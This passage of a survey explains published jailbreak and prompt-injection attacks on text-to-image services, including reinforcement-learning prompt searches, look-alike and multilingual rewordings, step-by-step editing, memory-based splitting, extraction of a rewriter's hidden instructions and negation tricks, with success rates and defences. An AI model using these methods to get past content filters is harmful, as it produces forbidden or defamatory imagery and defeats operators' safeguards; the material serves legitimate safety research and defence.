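An outsider attacking a commercial service usually has no access to the model's weights and can only send prompts and see the results. SneakyPrompt (2024) is designed for this situation. It uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which choices that earn a higher reward become more frequent, to replace the sensitive words in a prompt. The reward depends on whether the prompt passes the safety filter and how similar the result is to the target.

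Jiang and colleagues found that SneakyPrompt needed between 2 and 18 queries per prompt on average, depending on the safeguard and the collection. It always got past the word list, and it got past the text classifier for 46% to 88% of prompts. These bypass rates don't measure what the pictures contained. They are high partly because the search continues until a prompt gets through or the queries run out.

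When a service blocks a prompt, the attacker learns very little from the refusal. Lyu, Liu and colleagues had to deal with this in *PLA*, an attack from 2025. PLA trains a small network that feeds into a language model, and the language model writes the prompt. Each picture gets a loss L, which is low if the picture resembles both the forbidden text and a reference picture that the attacker made on an unfiltered generator. Without the target's weights, the software can't compute a gradient, so it estimates one by shifting the small network's parameters a little in opposite directions:

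```
slope ≈ [ L(ω + c·μ) − L(ω − c·μ) ] / 2c
```

The parameters are ω, the random direction is μ and the size of the shift is c. With c = 0.1 and losses of 0.60 and 0.56, the slope is 0.2, so the search moves the parameters in the direction opposite to μ. But if the service blocks both prompts, it returns two identical black pictures, so the losses are equal and the slope is zero, even if one prompt almost got through.

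PLA deals with this by continuing in its previous direction. If the first pictures are black and there is no previous direction, it replaces them with random noise. In a test on SDXL with prompts for adult content, the full method succeeded for 95% of prompts, compared with 78% without the random noise and 58% with the ordinary estimate of the slope. A prompt counted as a success if at least one of four pictures was successful.

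Across three open generators, PLA averaged 87% to 91% on the same best-of-four measure. However, it was tested against a prompt filter that was only a word list, the easiest kind to get past. On DALL-E 3, a 2023 OpenAI generator with its own safeguards, human raters judged 37% to 52% of prompts successful. That test covered only 20 prompts for adult content and 20 for violence.

JANUS, from 2026, learns a distribution, from which it can sample any number of prompts. It starts with two, one centred on the forbidden prompt and the other on a copy without the forbidden words. In the balloon example, these might be "a child holding a red balloon in a park" and "a child in a park". A single number α between 0 and 1 sets the mixture:

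```
p_α = α · N_forbidden + (1 − α) · N_clean
```

The filter catches most of the samples when α is near 1, while samples with α near 0 pass but produce few pictures containing a balloon. JANUS sends sampled prompts to the service and adjusts α according to a reward, which is zero for a blocked attempt and otherwise rises with the amount of forbidden content that an automatic scorer detects. Unlike an embedding search, it therefore optimises something close to the attacker's real goal, to the extent that the scorer is reliable.

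Zheng and colleagues tested JANUS on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, protected by a text classifier and an image checker. With eight pictures per prompt, JANUS succeeded for 43.2% of prompts, compared with 25.3% for the best earlier method. A simpler version with a single distribution passed the text filter more often (97% against 94%) but succeeded overall for only 27% of prompts, because fewer of the prompts that passed the filter produced a forbidden picture that the image checker missed (28% against 47%). JANUS took 88 seconds on average to find a successful prompt, about the same as SneakyPrompt (82 seconds) and far less than MMA-Diffusion (1,551 seconds).

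Commercial services were much harder to attack. JANUS succeeded for only 3.4% of prompts on DALL-E 3 and 2.6% on Midjourney, even with eight pictures. PLA's higher scores don't show that it is the better attack, because the two tests used different prompts and different judges. SneakyPrompt, which both tests included for comparison, scored 0.7% on DALL-E 3 with eight pictures in the JANUS test and 7% to 13% with four pictures in the PLA test.

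### Language models as prompt writers

Some attacks use a language model to rewrite prompts. Jiang and colleagues developed PromptTune by adapting AdvPrompter, a method for training a language model to write jailbreaks for other language models, for text-to-image systems. PromptTune uses Mistral-7B, a small open model. In the attack's simplest form, the model is instructed to reword a forbidden prompt, which takes 3.6 seconds and requires no search. These rewordings passed the word list in 70% to 91% of cases and the text classifier in 23% to 29%. The classifier can't single them out as gibberish because they read like ordinary sentences.

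An attacker with access to a protected generator can also train the model that rewords prompts. The model writes two rewordings of each forbidden prompt, the attacker submits both to the generator, and CLIP measures how well each resulting image matches the original prompt. Direct preference optimization then makes the model more likely to write the better of the two. After this training, 70% to 83% of the rewordings passed the text classifier, compared with 13% to 32% when the model was trained only on the better rewordings.

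The bypass rates again don't measure whether the pictures contained forbidden content. For two generators that developers had altered to avoid drawing adult content, Jiang and colleagues instead measured how well the picture matched the request, and training improved that match only slightly. The trained writer's rewordings also give other attacks a good starting point. When SneakyPrompt started from them, its bypass rate against the text classifier rose from 46% to 96% on one collection, and its average number of queries fell from 5.6 to 3.6.

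RPG-RT, Cao and colleagues' attack, trains a language model over ten rounds to rewrite prompts. The model rewrites each prompt 30 times, and the service either blocks the attempt, returns a harmless picture or returns a forbidden one. The training favours forbidden pictures over both other outcomes. It doesn't favour a harmless picture over a block, because a block suggests that the prompt still contained what the attacker was after. SneakyPrompt's reward, by contrast, does favour the harmless picture. Cao and colleagues chose a version of Vicuna without safety training, since a safety-trained language model, unlike the image generator, might refuse the job.

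They compared RPG-RT with older attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using 95 prompts for adult content, 30 pictures per prompt and an automatic detector as the judge. Success here means the share of all attempts that yielded a forbidden picture:

| | MMA-Diffusion | Prompting4Debugging | SneakyPrompt | RPG-RT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the target | weights | weights | outputs | outputs |
| Success against a word list | 19.9% | 28.3% | 29.3% | 81.0% |
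| Success against a text classifier | 6.8% | 24.6% | 43.1% | 63.2% |
| Success against the built-in image checker | 14.9% | 14.4% | 14.4% | 43.2% |
| Time per new prompt | 16.8 min | 17.5 min | 2.1 min | 2.1 s |

The figures for Prompting4Debugging are from the better of its two variants. The three older attacks and the generator are now outdated, but the table shows a shift from querying for each prompt to training in advance. RPG-RT first needs 9,000 queries and about 24 hours of training. It can then write a new prompt in 2.1 seconds without further queries, while SneakyPrompt uses about 50 queries for each one. RPG-RT therefore uses fewer queries in total after about 180 prompts. That suits someone testing a service systematically, or abusing it on a large scale, better than someone who wants one picture.

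On 94 prompts the writer had not seen before, its success rate against the image checker was 37.9%, not far below the 43.2% in the table. Combining a text classifier, an image checker and a generator steered away from adult content reduced the success rate to 13.9%. On DALL-E 3, the success rate was 31.3%, but that test used only ten prompts.

### Searching for a wrong picture

An attacker who wants to spoil another person's picture can reverse the embedding objective to push the prompt away from its original meaning. The character changes in *Robustness in Both Domains* came from such a search. QF-Attack, an early example from 2023, also uses CLIP's text encoder to guide the search and sends no queries to the generator. Lyu and colleagues group it with the many attacks that degrade pictures or distort and remove objects rather than aim for forbidden content.

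Replacing an object with a chosen one takes more precision. *On the Multi-modal Vulnerability of Diffusion Models* (2024) describes MMP-Attack, which does this by adding a suffix to the user's prompt. The paper found that a sentence's embedding depends more on its template than on its main object. If so, "a photo of a bicycle" and "a photo of a lemon" have similar embeddings, and a search guided by text alone gets only a weak signal about the object it is meant to change. MMP-Attack therefore also uses image features of the target object. Its suffixes transferred between Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1 with a success rate of a little over 70% in both directions on one measure.

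In *Misalignment Attack on Text-to-Image Models via Text Embedding Optimization and Inversion*, Du, Liu and Zhou (2025) start from a finished picture and look for a prompt that produces something similar while describing something else. They need the generator's weights. Their search adds noise to the target picture and lowers the error with which the denoiser predicts that noise:

```
L = average of ‖ ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, c) ‖²
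```

Here ε is the added noise, x_t the noisy picture at step t, and c the prompt's embedding. Training lowers the same quantity by adjusting the generator's weights while the captions stay fixed, whereas the attack changes the prompt and leaves the weights alone. Part of the prompt also stays fixed, so that it remains readable and carries the false description. If the target is a picture of a blue bicycle, for instance, the fixed part could read "a red bicycle". The search adjusts the vectors of the remaining tokens, then replaces each with the nearest token in a vocabulary without banned words.

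The attack counted as successful if the picture was similar enough to the target and the prompt contained no banned word. On everyday photographs, with three versions of Stable Diffusion and four word lists, it succeeded for 77.2% of targets with four pictures and 57.9% with one. MMA-Diffusion, which Du and colleagues adapted to the task by giving it captions of the target pictures, averaged about 61% and 42%. Many of the prompts still end in a string of unrelated words, which a person copying one from a forum might notice. Du and colleagues suggest filtering out text with odd grammar.

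### Noise and cost

An attacker who has a language model's weights can score a suffix exactly, because the same text always gives the same probabilities. A text encoder also gives the same output for the same text. Scores based on generated images vary, however, because each image starts from different random noise. The attacker therefore wants a prompt with a high average success rate across many noise samples, but a search can only estimate that average from the few images it has generated.

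Small samples make these estimates unreliable. Suppose one prompt yields a red balloon in 20% of pictures and another in 30%. If the search draws four pictures from each, the worse prompt does at least as well as the better one 53% of the time. Telling them apart reliably takes hundreds of pictures. Searches that work only on embeddings avoid this problem, but they optimise a proxy for what the pictures show.

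Testing a prompt also takes more computation when the output is a picture. Scoring one suffix on a language model takes a single run of the network, while generating one picture with Stable Diffusion takes 100 runs of the denoiser, assuming 50 steps and two noise predictions per step. The 9,000 queries for RPG-RT took 13.5 hours, or 5.4 seconds each, on hardware the researchers controlled. Commercial services add delays, fees and limits, which is why Lyu and colleagues tested only 40 prompts on them. Attacks on commercial chatbots also have to deal with sampling noise and fees, so the difference between image and language models is largest when the attacker has the weights.

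The same randomness helps an attacker who needs only one picture and already has a prompt that sometimes works. Against Stable Diffusion's image checker, MMA-Diffusion succeeded in 14.9% of single attempts, but Cao and colleagues found that 89.5% of its prompts succeeded at least once in 30 attempts. If every prompt had a 14.9% chance on each attempt, that figure would be 99%, so some prompts must have been much less likely to succeed than the average.

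## Rewording a request or spreading it over several steps

Automated searches need software, and often a graphics card or thousands of queries. Many attacks need none of these, because their prompts are ordinary sentences that anyone could write. They work because a prompt can describe how a thing looks without naming it, and because parts that are harmless alone can make a forbidden picture when they appear together.

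### Describing how a thing looks

Suppose a service forbids pictures of milk. A glass of white paint looks the same, so a user who asks for the paint gets a picture that most people will take for milk. Huang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Perception-guided Jailbreak against Text-to-Image Models*, built an attack on such look-alikes. For a forbidden word δ, the attacker wants a phrase θ that satisfies

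```
Sim( P(δ), P(θ) ) ≈ 1     and     Sim( S(δ), S(θ) ) ≪ 1
```

P stands for how something looks to a person, S for what the words mean, and Sim for similarity, which is at most 1. "White paint" meets both conditions for "milk", but "cream" meets only the condition on looks, so a filter that compares meanings would probably catch it.

The formula resembles the pair of conditions in *Mind the Gap*, but the weakness is different. In that attack, the generator recognises a forbidden concept that the filter misses. With a look-alike, the filter correctly interprets the prompt as a request for paint and the generator draws paint, but the viewer mistakes it for something else. A filter that interprets text better would therefore not be enough unless it could also predict how the finished picture will look.

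Nobody can calculate P directly, so Huang and colleagues had GPT-4 suggest the phrases. When they asked for words with a similar visual effect, it offered words with similar spelling, so they had to explain the idea with examples. Rewriting a prompt then took 5.5 seconds and required no queries to the target. Of 100 rewritten prompts, 72% passed the safeguards of DALL-E 3, and between 89% and 100% passed those of five other generators, all now old. These rates don't measure how many of the resulting pictures were objectionable.

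Huang and colleagues also asked GPT-4o, as a stand-in for a modern prompt filter, whether each of 1,000 prompts was harmful. It missed 12.2% of the originals and 43.8% of the rewritten versions. An operator can't solve this by banning the substitute phrases, because people also use phrases such as "white paint" in harmless requests.

### Dividing a scene into parts

When a forbidden subject is a whole scene, a user can describe its parts without naming it. If a service banned weddings, for example, the user could describe a woman in a long white dress, a man in a dark suit, rows of seated guests and many flowers. Deng and Chen (2023) automated this approach, which they called Divide-and-Conquer, in *Harnessing LLM to Attack LLM-Guarded Text-to-Image Models*. A language model lists the people, clothes, actions, objects and background, rewords any part that is sensitive by itself, and joins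 everything into a coherent text. Coherence mattered because DALL-E 3 and Midjourney had begun to use language models as filters, which rejected the gibberish that earlier searches produced.

Deng and Chen made 3,600 such texts from 100 forbidden prompts. Between 47% and 77% passed DALL-E 3's filter, depending on which language model did the rewriting. For erotic content, no model got more than 45% through. In a smaller test on Midjourney, 64% passed. These are again bypass rates, and the services have changed a great deal since 2023.

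The method can also produce prompts that are too long for some generators. When Huang and colleagues compared it with their own, some of the descriptions ran to more than 1,000 tokens. Only 30% got through on DALL-E 2 and 2% on Hunyuan, a Chinese generator, mainly because they exceeded length limits.

Describing a scene through its parts also loses anything that depends on a name. For example, a picture of a particular mayor's wedding has to show that mayor, not just any couple.

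### Political pictures

This problem is central to fake political images, where the person must be recognisable and the harm often lies in a combination. Pictures of the mayor or of a rival football club's scarf are fine, but a realistic picture of the mayor wearing the scarf could cause trouble before a local election. In *PC²*, Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 prompts that place 36 real public figures in far more serious scenes. In November 2025 they tested the prompts on OpenAI's image generator gpt-image-1 through three ChatGPT interfaces. None of the prompts produced a picture when written in plain English.

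Older rewording attacks did little better. On the 121 prompts that involved an object or a gesture, Divide-and-Conquer scored 0% because it turned the public figures into anonymous people. The perception-guided attack scored 5% because an object that only looks like a political symbol lacks its political meaning. If a description is detailed enough for the generator to identify the person, the filter can usually identify the person too.

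PC² keeps the detail in a prompt but splits it across languages. It replaces each name or symbol with a short description, translates the descriptions into as many as 72 languages, and uses automatic scores to choose languages in which the subject should seem less controversial. Mixing languages makes it harder for the filter to detect how the parts of the prompt are related.

| Interface | Plain English | Randomly chosen languages | Languages chosen by score |
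|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 27.9% | 86.3% |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 25.4% | 68.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0% | 31.7% | 76.3% |

These figures are stricter than bypass rates, because an attempt counted only if the service produced a picture in which a human rater could recognise both the person and the politically sensitive content. Sometimes the interface first offered several interpretations, and the researchers told it to go ahead with one.

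Danish and Hungarian, which GPT-4o translates almost perfectly, appeared fairly often in successful prompts, while Lao, which it translates badly, never did, so weak filtering in rare languages doesn't explain the result by itself. Prompts worked best when their wording was neither too vague nor too faithful. When Choi and colleagues ranked the candidate languages by score, success on GPT-4o was 73% at the vague end, 87% in the middle and 68% nearer the faithful end. The vague prompts often produced irrelevant pictures, and the service rejected the faithful ones more often.

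Mixing languages should work less well if the service translates prompts before checking them. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) reports that Imagen and DALL-E 3 returned every revised prompt in English, whereas GPT-Image with a newer language model translated only some of them. Choi and colleagues tested a related defence that translates the whole prompt into the language most relevant to its subject, which reduced the success rate to between 14% and 18%. Some prompts still got through because translating a description doesn't add the names that a filter looks for.

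The results also depend on what a service forbids. Google's Nano Banana Pro produced pictures for 76.7% of the original English prompts, so an attacker would often have needed no workaround. OpenAI has since replaced gpt-image-1 with newer generators.

### Editing a picture step by step

An attacker can also spread a request over several messages. Many services let users edit a picture in conversation, and *Chain-of-Jailbreak Attack for Image Generation Models via Step by Step Editing* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) used this to build forbidden pictures gradually. Suppose a service won't draw a sign that reads "The fair is cancelled". A user can ask for a sign that reads "The fair is not cancelled" and then ask the service to remove the word "not". The final picture contains the forbidden sentence even though neither message did.

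Wang and colleagues started with 150 requests that four services had refused and turned them into 1,070 editing sequences. Most involved written slogans, and about a fifth involved only pictures. Human raters judged 62.3% of the sequences successful on GPT-4o, 54.8% on GPT-4V, 32.5% on Gemini 1.5 and 27.6% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. When the researchers took 50 failed cases and spread the same change over three to five steps instead of two, the success rate rose with the number of steps.

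They also compared step-by-step editing with phrases borrowed from chatbot jailbreaks, such as role-play, an appeal to pity or an order to ignore earlier instructions. On a sample of 50 requests, these phrases worked at most 14% of the time, while step-by-step editing worked 60% to 86% of the time. The comparison favors editing, which had about seven sequences for each request, while each borrowed phrase had one attempt. But even single sequences worked at least about twice as often as the best borrowed phrase.

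Wang and colleagues attribute the attacks' success to safeguards that focus on the latest message and give too little weight to the conversation or the picture it will produce. When they added an instruction to describe the coming picture and decide whether it was safe, the four services stopped between 93% and 100% of 40 sequences that had previously worked on all of them. Asking only for the description stopped 26% on average, so the explicit safety decision accounted for most of the improvement. The test included only attacks, so it didn't measure how many ordinary edits the instruction would block.

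The four services date from 2023 and 2024. Conversational editing has since become a standard feature, and a later attack exploits the text of the conversation instead of the edited picture.

### Services that remember earlier messages

A user who has asked for a picture of a harbour may then type "make it evening", so the service needs some record of earlier messages to interpret "it". It may join all the messages, summarise them with a language model, or retrieve only the relevant ones. The generator then works from the combined description, but the prompt filter usually checks only the newest message.

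Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *When Memory Becomes a Vulnerability*, designed an attack called Inception around this difference. It divides a forbidden prompt along its grammar, so that each message adds a meaningful phrase. If the filter blocks a phrase, the attack rephrases it and divides it again. Zhao and colleagues explain the idea with a simple model. Let M be the harmfulness of the whole prompt and ω the level at which the filter blocks a message. If N messages share the harm equally, each carries M/N, and all of them pass when

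```
N > M / ω
```

For example, if M = 0.9 and ω = 0.4, three messages with a harmfulness of 0.3 each would pass. Real prompts don't divide so evenly, because a single word may account for most of the harmfulness, so the attack needs its second step of rephrasing blocked phrases.

APIs usually don't remember earlier prompts, so Zhao and colleagues built their own chat service for the main experiments. It used Stable Diffusion 3.5 to generate images and OpenAI's moderation tools to check text and images. They used GPT-4o to judge the results. Inception succeeded about 32% of the time, compared with 12.3% for the best earlier attack. Zhao and colleagues report that it also worked on DALL-E 3 and Imagen.

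One defense is to run the filter on the combined description as well. This is easy when the service writes a summary, because the filter can check that text. But some memory systems store messages as vectors and may combine them without producing any text for an ordinary prompt filter to check.

### Harmless pictures with harmless words

A picture of snails is harmless, and so is a sign with the name of the local football team, but a picture of the sign next to the snails insults the team. In *Multimodal Pragmatic Jailbreak on Text-to-image Models*, Liu, Lai and colleagues (2025) collected 1,400 prompts, each asking for a scene and a sign that are acceptable separately but harmful together. The prompts' content is much nastier than this example and includes hate speech and fraud.

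Across nine generators, the share of harmful pictures ranged from 7.4% to 69.1%. DALL-E 3's share was 68.2% of the pictures that passed OpenAI's filters, which corresponds to about 52% of all its prompts. These figures are approximate because GPT-4o judged the pictures, and it agreed with human labels on 74% of a sample.

The generators that could spell tended to produce the largest share of harmful pictures. DALL-E 3 wrote about half of the requested text fragments correctly, while the generator with the lowest share of harmful pictures wrote only 3.3% correctly, so it may have seemed safer partly because it spelled badly. Generators have since become much better at writing, and *TYPO* (2026) describes an attack in which a commercial service expands a harmful request into readable text inside the picture. This gives the attacker something close to an answer that a chatbot would refuse to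 give.

Prompt filters were almost useless against these combinations. Liu and colleagues tested each harmful prompt alongside four harmless variants, so a filter that let everything through would have been right 80% of the time. No prompt filter scored above 80.3% in any category, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview reached only about 71%, even with the most helpful instructions. Image checkers did slightly better than chance in some categories, but they were trained to find objectionable things in a picture. To detect the insult to the football team, a checker would have to read the sign and work out what its placement next to snails implies about the team.

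### Why persuasion works mainly on language models

Attackers reword requests to chatbots too, and Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two causes for the success of such attacks. One is competing objectives. Developers train a language model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can make these objectives conflict. One way is to ask the model to begin with an enthusiastic agreement, much like the opening that greedy coordinate gradient is designed to produce. When the researchers replaced the agreement with "Hello!", GPT-4 stopped giving the forbidden answers. Role-play similarly instructs the model to play a character who wouldn't refuse.

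The other cause is mismatched generalisation. A language model learns from a huge range of text, but its safety training covers a much narrower range, so it can understand some requests that it never learned to refuse. GPT-4 could read Base64, which encodes text as letters, digits and a few symbols, and sometimes answered harmful questions written that way. Wei and colleagues also count synonyms, translation and the splitting of sensitive words as examples of mismatched generalisation. In their tests on models from 2023, attacks based on the two causes succeeded on more than 96% of prompts. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) supports the idea of mismatched generalisation with newer experiments that combine techniques a model may resist individually.

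Attackers can't exploit competing objectives in a bare image generator because it has no objective of refusing requests. If a user claims to be a poor student who needs the picture for homework, the generator will most likely add a student to the picture. Zhao and colleagues give this as a reason why multi-turn attacks on chatbots don't carry over directly. A chatbot can leave an invented story in the background while answering the question, but an image generator's cross-attention draws on the whole prompt, so the story changes the picture and may crowd out the forbidden content.

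When a service has a language model in front of the image generator, a user can try to argue with that model. All four services in Wang and colleagues' experiment had one, but the borrowed chatbot phrases still rarely worked. The language models may have been trained to resist such phrases, or separate filters may have caught the requests anyway. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

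Mismatched generalisation does have a close counterpart in image services, the filter-generator gap. Wei and colleagues recommend that safety mechanisms be as sophisticated as the model they protect. An image service would therefore need a filter that can handle every language and kind of description the generator can use. To stop look-alikes, the filter would also need to account for visual resemblance, such as that between white paint and milk.

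Splitting a request and escalating gradually work on both kinds of system. A chatbot can combine the pieces because the earlier conversation is in its context, while an image service relies on its record of earlier messages or the picture it has already drawn. Attackers have less freedom with pictures, because irrelevant details in a description tend to end up in the image, whereas a chatbot can leave harmless small talk out of its answer.

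### When ordinary users write the same way

*Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters*, which appeared in April 2026, sorts the rewordings that ordinary users can write without any tools. Some refer to a famous painting or describe the subject as a statue made of marble or chocolate. Others present the scene as an educational poster or a fashion photograph, or place a threatening detail in an otherwise friendly story. The study made 150 attempts with each kind of rewording on each of four services:

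| Rewording | Gemini | Sora | Grok | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different material | 71.3% | 74.0% | 73.7% | 69.3% |
| Reference to art | 62.0% | 66.7% | 69.3% | 59.7% |
| Ambiguous action | 59.3% | 62.3% | 63.0% | 58.7% |
| Educational framing | 50.0% | 54.7% | 56.7% | 52.0% |
| Fashion or lifestyle scene | 50.7% | 49.3% | 54.0% | 51.3% |

Such simple prompts can compete with automated searches. On an old version of Stable Diffusion, changing the material succeeded for 71.5% of prompts when the attacker could make four pictures for each. Of the automated searches in the same comparison, PLA reached 86.6% and SneakyPrompt 37.9%.

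These success rates depend heavily on what counts as a violation. An automatic checker may label a picture of a nude marble statue unsafe, even though it would be unremarkable in a museum catalogue. The study relied on existing checkers and the researchers' own inspection, so some pictures counted as successes may not break the operator's rules.

Every day, operators receive legitimate prompts that can look exactly like an attacker's. A sculptor may want to see a figure in marble before carving it, a midwife may need a poster about pregnancy, and a newspaper may want an illustration of a robbery. An attacker may differ from these users only in what they plan to do with the picture.

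Strict rules can therefore block harmless requests too. *How AI image tools can be tricked into making political propaganda*, a January 2026 Help Net Security article about an earlier version of the political-image study, reports that one strict system instruction stopped every attack but also blocked ordinary political requests, in some cases all of the harmless prompts in the test.

A more selective check can still block many more ordinary users than attackers. Choi and colleagues gave LlavaGuard, an image checker that can follow written rules, a detailed policy on political pictures. It caught 47.8% of the forbidden pictures and wrongly flagged one of 207 harmless ones. If one in every 1,000 political pictures on a service were forbidden, a checker with those rates would stop about 48 forbidden pictures and about 480 harmless ones in every 100,000.

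## Prompt injection through the language model in an image service

The rewordings covered so far work by changing what a prompt describes. When a service puts a language model with hidden instructions in front of the image generator, an attacker can also give that model instructions of their own. This makes prompt injection in the strict sense possible, and Alt and colleagues consider such services about as vulnerable to it as language models are.

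The language model in front is often a prompt rewriter. Generators draw better pictures from detailed prompts than from the few words most people type, so the rewriter supplies the details. If a user asked ChatGPT for a fluffy cat when it still used DALL-E 3, the language model might write a paragraph about gray and white fur, a sunny window ledge and a pale blue curtain, and send that to the generator. The user saw the picture and a short remark, but not the paragraph. With R for the rewriter and s for its hidden instructions, the service computes

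```
picture = G( R(s, p), z )
```

The generator G receives only the text that the language model R produces from the user's prompt p and the instructions s. An attacker who rewords a request is looking for a p that still describes the forbidden content after R rewrites it, while one who injects an instruction is trying to make R disregard or reveal s.

### Working out the filters from the outside

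In *Exposing the Guardrails*, Villa, Mirza and Pöpper (2025) studied both kinds of attack on OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3. They took 42 harmful prompts from earlier research, combined each with three opening phrases and translated the results, which gave 3,402 prompts in 27 languages. OpenAI retired both models in May 2026, so the details are out of date. But current services still combine a language model, filters and an image generator, and few outside studies have examined such a service so closely.

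OpenAI had not published the design of its filters, so Villa and colleagues inferred it mainly from response times. A quick refusal must come from an early check that needs little computation. On DALL-E 2, they tried 25 banned words and a slightly misspelled version of each. The service rejected the correctly spelled words within a quarter of a second and the misspelled ones later. This suggests that the service used a word list, followed by a slower check that caught what the list missed.

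DALL-E 3's quickest rejection took 1.07 seconds, compared with less than 0.14 seconds for DALL-E 2, probably because the rewriter ran before any filter. A slow first filter could also explain the delay, but DALL-E 3 sometimes rejected a prompt and later accepted the identical text, which would happen if a rewriter worded its output differently each time. Most rejections came within five seconds. A small group came after about 12.5 seconds, slightly later than most finished pictures, which suggests that the service also checked images after generating them.

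A leak in ChatGPT's web interface let Villa and colleagues time the rewriting and the drawing separately. The server sent the rewritten prompt to the user's browser while the language model was still writing it, although the page never displayed it. In 362 runs with harmless prompts, a cutoff at 4.8 seconds separated the two stages almost perfectly. Of the 40 error messages they then collected, those that cited the content policy came early, before any picture could exist, while those that reported a problem with DALL-E all came after the cutoff. OpenAI acknowledged the leak when Villa and colleagues reported it.

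Villa and colleagues used this evidence to reconstruct the order of the stages. In DALL-E 3, the language model rewrote or refused the prompt, a text filter checked the rewritten version, and an image checker examined the finished picture. The system may also have compared the prompt's embedding with those of known harmful prompts. DALL-E 2 had no rewriter, so its text filter checked the user's own words. The order of the stages is better supported than the account of how each filter worked, which the team partly inferred from OpenAI's documents and earlier research.

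DALL-E 3 and its predecessor, DALL-E 2, filtered prompts differently. In a comparison of 84 prompts, DALL-E 3 rejected 11 that DALL-E 2 accepted and accepted 8 that DALL-E 2 rejected. DALL-E 2 also refused 23 of 100 rewritten prompts that DALL-E 3 had already turned into images.

Response time also helps an attacker. A search such as PLA gets the same black picture whether a prompt fails at the first filter or the last, but the delay shows roughly how many checks the prompt passed, so the attacker can use it to judge whether prompts are getting closer to passing them all.

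### Exposing the hidden instructions

Villa and colleagues also tried to obtain the rewriter's instructions by asking for them. ChatGPT could answer in text, but the programming interface (API) returned only a picture and the rewritten prompt, so there they asked the language model to include its instructions in the rewritten prompt. Each method produced a set of rules. Both sets forbade pictures of public figures, but only the API's set encouraged diversity among the people in a picture.

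This is prompt injection by any of the definitions, since typed text led the language model to disregard the operator's wishes. The image generator was not involved. The rules leaked through the rewritten prompt, which OpenAI returned to users, presumably to help them improve their requests.

A language model that receives such a request may also invent plausible rules or leave out real ones. Villa and colleagues therefore asked repeatedly and compared the answers, which varied for the API. They also suggest testing whether the service follows the extracted rules, for instance by asking for an image of a public figure. Such a test can confirm that a rule exists, but not that the list is complete.

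### Softened requests

The rewriter also changed harmful prompts that it didn't refuse. Villa and colleagues measured this with OpenAI's moderation tool, which gives a text a score from 0 to 1 in each of 11 categories of harm. They treated the 11 scores as a vector M and compared its length before and after rewriting:

```
change = ( ‖M_revised‖ − ‖M_original‖ ) / ‖M_original‖ × 100%
```

Suppose a prompt scores 0.8 and 0.6 in two categories and 0 in the rest, so its vector has length 1.0. If the rewritten version scores 0.16 and 0.12 in those two categories, its vector has length 0.2, a change of −80%. The two vectors point in the same direction, so the theme is the same and only the severity has dropped.

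For 33 English prompts that DALL-E 3 accepted, rewriting lowered the harshness scores by a mean of 64% and a median of 84%. The mean drop is much smaller than the median, so the rewriter must have left some prompts nearly as harsh as before or made them harsher. The scores measure the text, not the pictures, but they suggest that the rewriter worked as an extra safeguard.

That safeguard depends on the language model's safety training, which is mostly in English. Villa and colleagues found that DALL-E 3 tended to accept more prompts in languages with few web pages, though acceptance varied widely between these languages. Using an automatic classifier, they counted more than 2.3 times as many harmful pictures from Yiddish prompts as from the English originals, and more than 1.4 times as many from Maori prompts.

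A CLIP encoder trained mainly on English captions would probably extract little meaning from a Yiddish sentence. DALL-E 3 could draw what one described because the rewriter translated it and passed on a clear English description. The attack in Yiddish therefore depended on the same rewriter that made these prompts less dangerous in English. However, using a rare language doesn't guarantee success. In the later tests on ChatGPT by Choi and colleagues, no successful prompt included Lao.

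OpenAI has since published figures on a more capable version of this arrangement. ChatGPT Images 2.0, released in April 2026, has an instant mode and a thinking mode, in which a reasoning model plans the picture. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports a test with 3,112 prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures, which OpenAI ran more than once in thinking mode to collect enough violations:

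| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures that broke the rules, before blocking | 22.0% | 6.7% |
| Share of those that the filters caught | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Forbidden pictures that got through, as a share of all pictures | 0.9% | 0.8% |

OpenAI attributes the drop in the first row to training that teaches the thinking model to turn a harmful request into a safe one. Yet the last row is almost the same for both modes, because the filters missed a larger share of what remained in thinking mode. Presumably the thinking model had already dealt with the obvious cases, which filters catch most easily. When a rewriter and a filter fail on the same prompts, they protect a service less than you would expect from their separate scores.

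### Negation between two models

An attacker who knows a rule can look for requests that comply with it but still produce what it was meant to prevent. Suppose the rewriter's instructions forbid it to mention Sunfizz, an invented brand of lemonade. If a user asks for a bottle of Sunfizz, the rewriter leaves out the name and the user gets a picture of some other bottle. If the user asks for a bottle that is not Sunfizz, the rewriter may keep the name in its text because the request appears to comply with the rule. The generator then receives both "not" and "Sunfizz", gives little weight to the "not", and draws the brand.

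Villa and colleagues found this weakness in DALL-E 3 while testing its rules on public figures and copyrighted characters. The language model interpreted the negation correctly, but the negation had no effect on the image model's output. As supporting evidence, they used an openly available CLIP model to embed a description of a named politician and its negation, and the two embeddings had a cosine similarity of 0.956.

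That number is weaker evidence than it looks, because it comes from a model other than DALL-E 3's encoder, and two sentences that share almost all their words would have similar embeddings anyway. The pictures are more convincing because they show what the prompt had excluded. Villa and colleagues published two examples and did not report how often the attack worked.

The negation attack goes through the language model, but it exploits a filter-generator gap, with the rewriter in the place of the filter. It isn't an injection, because the user doesn't ask the rewriter to ignore its rules, and the rewriter follows them exactly. Making the hidden instructions harder to override therefore wouldn't prevent it.

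### When one model reads and draws

Newer systems blur the boundary between the language model and the generator. *UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes unified multimodal models, which take in and produce both text and pictures. Some predict a picture piece by piece, as they predict words. Others refine text and pictures together step by step, or predict the words in order and make the picture by removing noise. The paper counts GPT-5 and Gemini among these models. It cites Nano Banana, Google's image model, as an example of the shift towards generators that follow high-level instructions and use reference images to remake whole scenes.

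In the piece-by-piece design, the model generates the picture as a continuation of the sequence that contains the operator's instructions and the user's message. An injected instruction can therefore affect the picture directly, without a written prompt in between. Such a model can also learn to refuse, which the network inside Stable Diffusion cannot do.

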